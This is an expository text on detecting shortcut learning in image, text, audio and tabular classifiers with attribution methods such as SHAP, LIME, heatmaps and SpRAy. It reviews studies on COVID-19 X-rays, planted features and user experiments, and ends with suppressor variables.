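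A low score also applies only to the model that the designer has trained. A new forest trained without the 20 copies still reached a macro-F1 of 0.987, but the chlorine and turbidity columns, which had scored 0.001 combined, now scored about 0.02 each. A different version of SHAP may explain part of this change, but the fact that one model barely used a column doesn't show that the column is harmless.

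Leakage can also come from how researchers divide the rows, which a ranking of columns cannot reveal. The station took a reading every second or two, so neighbouring rows were almost identical. Neji and colleagues split the rows at random, which left most test rows with close neighbours in the training data. On a later release of the data, a forest using the eight original columns scored 0.976 with a random split but 0.341 when it trained on earlier rows and predicted later ones.

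### Reading heatmaps one at a time

In an image, a shortcut is usually a region or a pattern, so designers look at heatmaps instead of a ranking. An early example was a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The best-known medical example is from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as those groups and examined what they had learned. They used two datasets:

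| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images of 262 patients, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, from the NIH hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia |

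Dataset I resembles the data behind the published detectors. All of its positive images come from one source and all of its negative images from another, so a network could label every image correctly by using any consistent difference between the sources. In the invented example of the two hospitals, by comparison, the tag was wrong a fifth of the time.

The networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images and poorly on external ones, even though the researchers had expected that dataset to be safer to train on because its images came from a single region.

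A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The label "positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since X-rays in scientific publications probably show clearer signs of disease than those of patients who tested positive. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

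They then made heatmaps with *Expected Gradients*, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages the results over many baseline images. Their baselines were training images without COVID-19. Using these images avoids the problem that a single black baseline causes with black markers.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that technicians put on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the positive and negative images. Other heatmaps highlighted arrows that appeared only in the images from publications, or the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The heatmap for one positive image was brightest in the bottom corners, and the heatmap for another highlighted only the diaphragm. Apart from the lungs, radiologists do not normally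 use any of these regions to look for COVID-19.

To search more broadly, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is medically reasonable, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Because this method finds any difference between two sets of images, whether or not the COVID-19 detector uses it, the researchers ran the detector on the redrawn images. Its answers reliably changed, which shows that the redrawing had altered most of what the detector relied on, but not which alterations mattered.

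To test the markers separately, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the network's predicted odds of COVID-19. The swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million.

Any change to an image might affect a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. This is convincing evidence that the marker's content mattered for these two images. In a similar test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. This raised the log odds by 6.57,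 and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

The markers help explain why the networks did badly on external data. DeGrave and colleagues warn that other confounds may also be present in external data, so that a network does well there for the wrong reasons. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, and both tasks were done well on images from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could use sex as a shortcut in both. The patient's position also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in the two datasets.

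The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Half of the performance disappeared on external data, and confounds that carried over to that data could account for part of the rest. The researchers did not measure how large that part was, so their conclusion is plausible but not exact. Because confounds can carry over, designers should examine heatmaps even when a model passes an external test.

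### Sorting heatmaps into groups

A person who reads a few dozen heatmaps may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the grouping method from Lapuschkin and colleagues, makes such patterns easier to find. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation for every image in a class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance within each cell.
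3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Find groups of heatmaps that have many links within the group and few to the rest.
5. Show a person some examples from each group.

The fourth step gives the method its name. It uses a matrix W, which has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and a matrix D, which has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The *spectrum* is the list of eigenvalues of the matrix

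L = D − W

Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a matrix. For this matrix, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

Take six heatmaps, of which three highlight a horse and three highlight a tag. If every heatmap has links to the other two in its group and to nothing else, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If we add one link between a horse heatmap and a tag heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now only one zero, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue still suggests two groups. SpRAy looks for such a jump, called an *eigengap*, and then assigns each heatmap to a group with a standard clustering method. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.)

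They applied SpRAy to two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a long-standing benchmark of photographs in 20 classes. One model was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patterns of light and dark in different parts of an image. The two models scored similarly on horses, with 82% and 80% average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images of horses above other images.

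SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse". One group of heatmaps highlighted a horse and its rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The other two highlighted a source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag, which came from a website of horse pictures. The neural network's heatmaps for "horse" formed a single group.

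When the researchers sorted the photographs themselves, the result reflected the colours and layout of the scenes and did not reveal the tag. The tag covers only a few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a heatmap.

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Such a check is necessary because researchers dispute whether a highlighted watermark always means that the model relies on it.

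The researchers had already noticed the horse tag by reading heatmaps, so finding it again was a fairly easy test. The aeroplane result is more impressive because they had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing a problem with the aeroplanes. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips. When they ran SpRAy, the eigengaps for "aeroplane" were unusually large, and one of the groups consisted of heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom borders.

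To confirm this, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Mirroring the photograph, cropping it, or using a random colour or random noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, while sky-blue strips lowered it much less than randomly coloured ones. In photographs of other things, sky-blue strips gave comparatively high scores for "aeroplane". The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, so the shortcut was minor, but it might cause false alarms when a camera points at an empty sky.

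SpRAy also helps designers decide where to look first. A small second eigenvalue means a class's heatmaps fall into at least two nearly separate groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ordered the 20 classes by this eigenvalue, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier and "aeroplane" came third for the neural network. A person still has to interpret every group, because a group can be harmless. For example, SpRAy would also separate front and side views of horses if the model recognised them in different ways.

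### What newer methods add

The COVID-19 and horse studies used models that are now long out of date. Researchers still use SpRAy as a baseline, but work from 2026 shows its limitations and suggests alternatives.

SpRAy works best when a shortcut appears in a distinct part of the image, such as a corner or border. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, tried it on a model that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. The eigengap suggested nine groups, but a plot of the heatmaps showed no clear separation between them. Heatmaps from different groups repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, which a good model should use.

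The researchers' own method, *Detect*, uses an image generator to alter one property of a face at a time and measures how the model's score changes. It indicated that one glasses detector with 99.7% accuracy was also sensitive to eyebrow height, frame style and clothing. Eyebrows are so close to glasses that a heatmap can hardly show whether a model uses one or both.

Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy is unreliable when a spurious feature occurs together with the object. They based this on a visual inspection of results from only one task, using a version of SpRAy they rebuilt from its published description. Still, the conclusion makes sense, because a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not which property of that part mattered. Detect is also imperfect, because its generator cannot always change one property without slightly changing others.

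SpRAy also requires a person to decide which groups represent shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate part of this decision by comparing the heatmaps of three models. The first is the model being examined. The second is a reference model that learned the same task from data in which the suspected shortcut hardly predicts the label. The third predicts the suspected shortcut itself, such as the hospital that an X-ray came from.

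Suppose the first model's heatmap highlights the lungs and a tag, the reference model's highlights the lungs, and the hospital model's highlights the tag. The method divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells by their scores. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the reference model's ranks can explain from the ranks of the other two. If u, v and w are the ranks for the examined model, the hospital model and the reference model, the shortcut score for the image is

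correlation(what is left of u after removing w, what is left of v after removing w)

In this example, the tag is left in both, so the correlation is high, and the cells that contribute most to it show where the tag is. Swapping the roles of the reference model and the hospital model gives a second map, which shows where the hospital model uses the same evidence as the reference model. The method then uses both maps to sort the images into groups. The researchers usually formed eight groups and let an image belong partly to several.

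Achara and colleagues tested this on five image collections into which they had built strong spurious correlations. In chest X-rays where the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs, the shortcut maps highlighted the shadow of the breast or areas below the lungs, while the maps of legitimate evidence highlighted the lungs. In portraits where sex predicted hair colour, the ten most typical images of one group mostly showed blond men, and the model was wrong about nine of the ten. The groups also helped to predict errors. The researchers formed the groups on half of the test images and used them to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. That fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors in that half.

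Masking experiments gave the maps mixed support. Hiding the regions of legitimate evidence reduced accuracy more than hiding random regions in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Hiding the shortcut regions often maintained or improved accuracy, as hoped, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between the model's best and worst subgroups. In the skin images, some shortcut regions were close to or overlapped the lesion, the same difficulty Chen and colleagues had with glasses.

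The method also requires the designer to suspect a particular feature, have labels for it, and have enough balanced data to train the reference model. A designer with that much balanced data might simply use the reference model instead, since its accuracy varied less between subgroups for every dataset and network in these experiments. The method is therefore most useful for examining a model already in use and showing which images a known shortcut affects.

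Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, search for shortcuts without naming a suspect in advance and describe what they find in words. They divide a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silence different combinations of pieces and record how the classifier's score changes. As in LIME, they train a simpler model to predict these scores and use it to identify which pieces matter, but they use a random forest instead of a linear model. They then keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.

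Six AI models that can interpret sound then describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from one class and picks out five recurring concepts that are not common in other classes. A concept is kept if it comes up in at least three of the six sets, which protects against mistakes that only one or two models make.

To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, then tested the classifiers on recordings with and without the second sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected.

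| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

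Recall fell significantly for the first four classifiers, which indicates that they had learned their shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four. For the bird classifier, it reported only a "continuous sound", and a designer would have to listen to the recordings to work out that this was wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly reported nothing about clocks. None of the accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained on recordings without them.

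This result is promising, but it comes from only five pairs of sounds, and the researchers knew what to look for. A designer who didn't know this would also have to deal with misleading concepts. The "sneezing" was probably a small dog's high-pitched bark. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the method returned "explosion", apparently because dense applause sounds like one. It also returned "beep", which may have been music that the silencing had cut short, since half of the 30 applause recordings contained music. Bolaños and colleagues count the ability to find such unexpected sounds as a strength of the method. But a designer cannot tell from the descriptions alone whether the classifier relied on the music or the music just happened to be playing during the applause.

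## Can people find a shortcut nobody told them about?

In many of the examples so far, somebody had planted the shortcut or already suspected it. A designer checking a new model usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, so she has to notice for herself that something in the explanations looks wrong.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that people can find a shortcut nobody told them about is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

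The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier labeled eight correctly and mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

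| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the researchers had planted a flaw that was easy to see in the photographs they showed. Both of the model's mistakes also pointed to it, and nearly half of the students named snow before seeing any explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

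*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with comparison groups and 242 people recruited online. It tested whether participants could predict the classifier's answers, which requires understanding its rule. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so recognising the animal didn't help. Most groups saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests. One group's heatmaps marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier.

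| Heatmap during study | Correct predictions in the last test |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 67.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% |
| Gradient | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to mark broad regions. Over all three tests, people did significantly better with SmoothGrad, Occlusion or Grad-CAM than with no heatmap. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment, because it rules out the possibility that any heatmap helps by making people look harder.

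None of the methods helped people with a different task, predicting when a standard network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to heatmaps showing where to look but not which property matters there, the same limitation seen with the glasses detector. As evidence, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Heatmaps that reflected the model more accurately on a standard test were no more useful to people.

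### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what the shortcut is. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they added the tag to every training X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class.

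A network might ignore a planted feature, so the researchers checked each one with a *spurious score*. For a feature c that goes with class j, it is

score = P(model answers j once c is added, given that it did not answer j before)

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. They therefore knew what each network relied on before they looked at any explanation.

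They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their own guide, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used this to define three measures:

- *Known-signal detection* compares the spurious network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score means that the method finds the tag.
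- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal networks for an untagged image. It represents a designer who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images to look at. A high score is bad, because it means that the spurious network's heatmaps look normal.
- *False alarm* compares the two networks' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is bad here too, because it means that a normal network looks as if it relies on the tag. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

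Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

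All four methods found the tag at least moderately well in images that contained it. They failed on the blur, where known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.21. A blurred background, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot describe, has no distinct object to highlight.

The false-alarm scores are also worrying, because the normal networks ignored the tag and yet their heatmaps matched the ideal one almost as well as the spurious networks' did. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal networks' heatmaps matched it better (0.76 compared with 0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a network relied on the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) examines this problem using watermarks.

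Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the heatmaps gave no sign of an unknown tag, but the scores support this for only one of the four methods, Guided Backprop. A low score means that the spurious and normal networks produced different heatmaps. Guided Backprop scored 0.75, while the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity by the researchers' own guide. The results for knees and dogs are much the same.

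The low scores also do not show that a designer would have noticed anything. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points might produce quite different heatmaps, and the researchers report no such comparison. In practice, a designer has only one model and no normal copy to compare it with.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more basic problem with the cause-for-concern score. They invented an ideal explanation method for a network that used a stripe to distinguish hearts from ovals. Even for images without the stripe, the method's heatmaps often highlighted the place where the stripe would have been. The method should have scored low, but it scored 0.991, while heatmaps of noise scored 0.996. Because the scores barely differ between a perfect method and a useless one, they are poor evidence for either side.

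### Planted words

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on film reviews and Wikipedia comments that included LIME but not SHAP. They invented words that did not occur in the original texts and inserted them in extra training examples. In some datasets, a single planted word determined the label. In others, the label depended on whether two words appeared together, or on their order.

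To confirm that the networks had learned these shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels could be predicted only from the planted words. The networks got at least 99.7% right, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data. The researchers then measured precision, which is the share of the one or two highest-ranked words that were planted words. They used BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The ranges below cover three collections of texts:

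| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME found single words almost perfectly in both BERT and the LSTM. Gradients were excellent for BERT but often found only one word of a pair in the LSTM. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go an average of 26 words down the LSTM's ranking to find both words that together determined the label.

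Precision also depended on the settings used. The Integrated Gradients scores for BERT in the table use a placeholder for a hidden word as the baseline. With the symbol that pads out short texts instead, precision for two words fell to between 0.14 and 0.47. LIME used 3,000 variants of each text. With only 100, its precision for BERT on ordered pairs in long film reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

In this test, some methods reliably put a planted word at the top of the list when the text contained it. The test did not involve people, but a strange word at the top of a list is easier to notice than a patch on a heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people with no machine-learning expertise could use such lists to recognise a flaw that nobody had planted. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages in their newsgroup data, and 99% of those messages were about atheism.

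Ribeiro et al. showed people explanations from two classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. One, trained on the original messages, was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of external web pages. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of the spurious words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Participants were good at picking the second classifier despite its lower held-out score, especially when they saw LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick. This is good evidence that people can recognise a real spurious feature without a hint. But comparing two models is easier than judging one alone, and a designer rarely has a cleaned-up version to compare.

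### When people judge a single model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people judged models for recognising dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

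- SmoothGrad heatmaps.
- Concept activation scores from a method called TCAV. The user collects examples of a concept, such as images with tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept.
- A ranking of the training images by their influence on the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
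|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the spurious model conclusively. Among those who had been told what might be wrong, only the concept activation (TCAV) group rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage here because it gives a separate score for each concept someone has chosen to test, but this also means it cannot reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of.

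All three explanations lowered uninformed participants' median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the normal model kept its rating of 4, so these participants could tell the models apart to some extent. The influential images also lowered the normal model's rating, which suggests general doubt about both models. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using a model.

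A study of 457 hospital clinicians suggests that expert knowledge may not solve the problem. The clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), half saw an AI model's advice with explanations and half saw the advice alone. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The drop was 2.3 points smaller with explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

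The explanations did contain a clue. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that this was odd, but they were busy diagnosing a patient. A designer looking for flaws might do better.

More recent user studies mostly ask other questions, although some of their results are relevant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, and the last increase was not significant. In another experiment, with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations improved understanding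 more than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. (A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.)

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature-importance scores with two kinds of counterfactual for a model that estimates house prices. Compared with no explanation, only the counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved both understanding and trust. These studies did not test whether people could find shortcuts, but they give some reason to show designers what changes a prediction as well as which features score highly.

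Telling people in advance what problem to look for may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave people making parole decisions a chart of how much each feature contributed to the model's bias, and their decisions became fairer. Like the informed participants in the dog-breed study, they did not have to discover for themselves what to look for.

### Information that people cannot see

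People may miss signs of a shortcut that are present in an explanation. To measure this, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. The classifier's accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, and guessing would score 0.5.

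In theory, a perfect classifier's training loss would be 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures in bits how much two sets of explanations differ. Real classifiers usually didn't reach this loss, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted features were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. For heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

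| Planted feature | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The "unaffected" images lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class that the feature did not predict. The heatmaps for unaffected images of 3D shapes showed no sign of a shortcut that a person would recognise, yet the classifier was almost always right. Influential training images did better than heatmaps on the flat shapes but worse on the 3D ones, and a concept-based method usually did worst.

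Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that some explanations may work for unknown shortcuts, but the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the image did not have to contain it. The classifier had learned from 140 correctly labeled networks, half of which relied on that feature. A designer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The experiment does show that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, which makes it worth looking for better ways to reveal those traces.

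People might find an unknown shortcut if the features a model uses were described in words. Bolaños and colleagues did this for sound, and *DEXTER* (2025) does it for images with the help of an image generator. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled, which a designer could find odd without suspecting anything beforehand. In DEXTER's user study, 100 people judged how well its pictures matched the regions that the classifier used, but the study didn't test whether they could find a shortcut with it.

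### Tracing an error back to the training images

A heatmap covers only the image being explained, which is a problem when the model makes a mistake because its shortcut is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* proposes looking at the training images instead. The method first scores how strongly each training image influenced the prediction:

S = cos(gradient of the error on the test image, gradient of the error on the training image)

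Both gradients describe how the error would change if the network's weights changed. If they point in similar directions, S is close to 1, and further training on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. If S is negative, such training would increase the error on the test image. The method then computes how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed, and draws the result as a heatmap over that image.

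To test this, the researchers put a red square in the corner of every training photograph of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep for cows in the test photographs, which had no squares. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the red square, and the new heatmap highlighted the square in them.

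Grad-CAM was the only ordinary attribution method in this comparison, and some others might have done better. SHAP, for example, can give a missing feature a negative score if some of the background images contain it, as with the untagged X-rays in the earlier example. Many background images drawn at random from these training photographs would contain the square.

The researchers also checked the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. This lowered the error on the related test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that matter for learning. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for in both tests, and they did not try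 the method with users who lacked that knowledge.

In the two-hospital example, a designer could start with ill patients from hospital B whom the model had classified as healthy. If the most influential training images were of ill patients from hospital A and their tags were highlighted, she would have reason to suspect the tags without having set out to check them. This approach needs a mistake to start from, and there may be hardly any mistakes if the shortcut is almost always right in the held-out data, as in the first COVID-19 dataset.

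## Can an attribution highlight a feature that is not a shortcut?

An attribution can highlight a feature that the model does not use. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted a planted tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did. An attribution can also highlight a feature that the model uses and that is relevant to the task, and deleting that feature would make the model worse.

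### Used, informative and harmful

A designer who sees a highlighted tag may draw three separate conclusions: that the model uses the tag, that the tag predicts the label, and that the model would predict better without it. A model *uses* a feature if changing only that feature in the input changes the output. A feature is *informative* if it is statistically associated with the label, and *harmful* if relying on it makes predictions worse where the model will be used.

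| Feature | Used | Informative | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity in the lung | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital tag that the model relies on | Yes | Yes, at hospitals A and B | Yes, at a new hospital |
| Hospital tag that the model ignores | No | Yes, at hospitals A and B | No |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Usually not |

Suppressors are the least intuitive of these. Suppose the exposure of an X-ray machine varies, making the whole image lighter or darker. The brightness of the lung is then the label (1 for ill, −1 for healthy) plus the exposure, and that of a blank corner is the exposure alone. The best model subtracts the corner from the lung, which leaves the label. The table shows the four possible images, which also serve as the background data for SHAP.

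| Patient | Exposure | Lung | Corner | Model's score | SHAP value of lung | SHAP value of corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ill | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The corner's average attribution, ignoring signs, is 1, the same as the lung's. In the second and third images, all the attribution goes to the corner. Yet the corner is equally bright in ill and healthy patients, so a model that used only the corner would be right half the time. If the designer deleted the corner and retrained the model, the model could no longer tell the second image from the third, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

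*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an example of the same form, taken from earlier work by Haufe and others. It proves that several explainable AI (XAI) methods, namely gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all assign importance to the suppressor. Shuffling a feature's values and measuring the increase in errors does too, because the model makes more errors when the suppressor is shuffled.

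Looking only at the top of the ranking does not solve the problem. In their more general version, the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, and the best model's weights have the ratio

weight of suppressor / weight of informative feature = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's.

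Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and age gets a high attribution. A high attribution for sex or race may also mean that the model is removing the influence of sex or race from another feature.

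Whether such an attribution is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should be called important only if it has a statistical dependency with the label. But SHAP explains the model's output, and the model does subtract the corner's brightness. Haufe and colleagues reply that even "using a feature" is ambiguous here. Raising the exposure brightens both the lung and the corner and leaves the score unchanged, but brightening only the corner lowers the score. SHAP therefore shows reasonably well what the output depends on, but a designer looking for shortcuts needs to know more than that.

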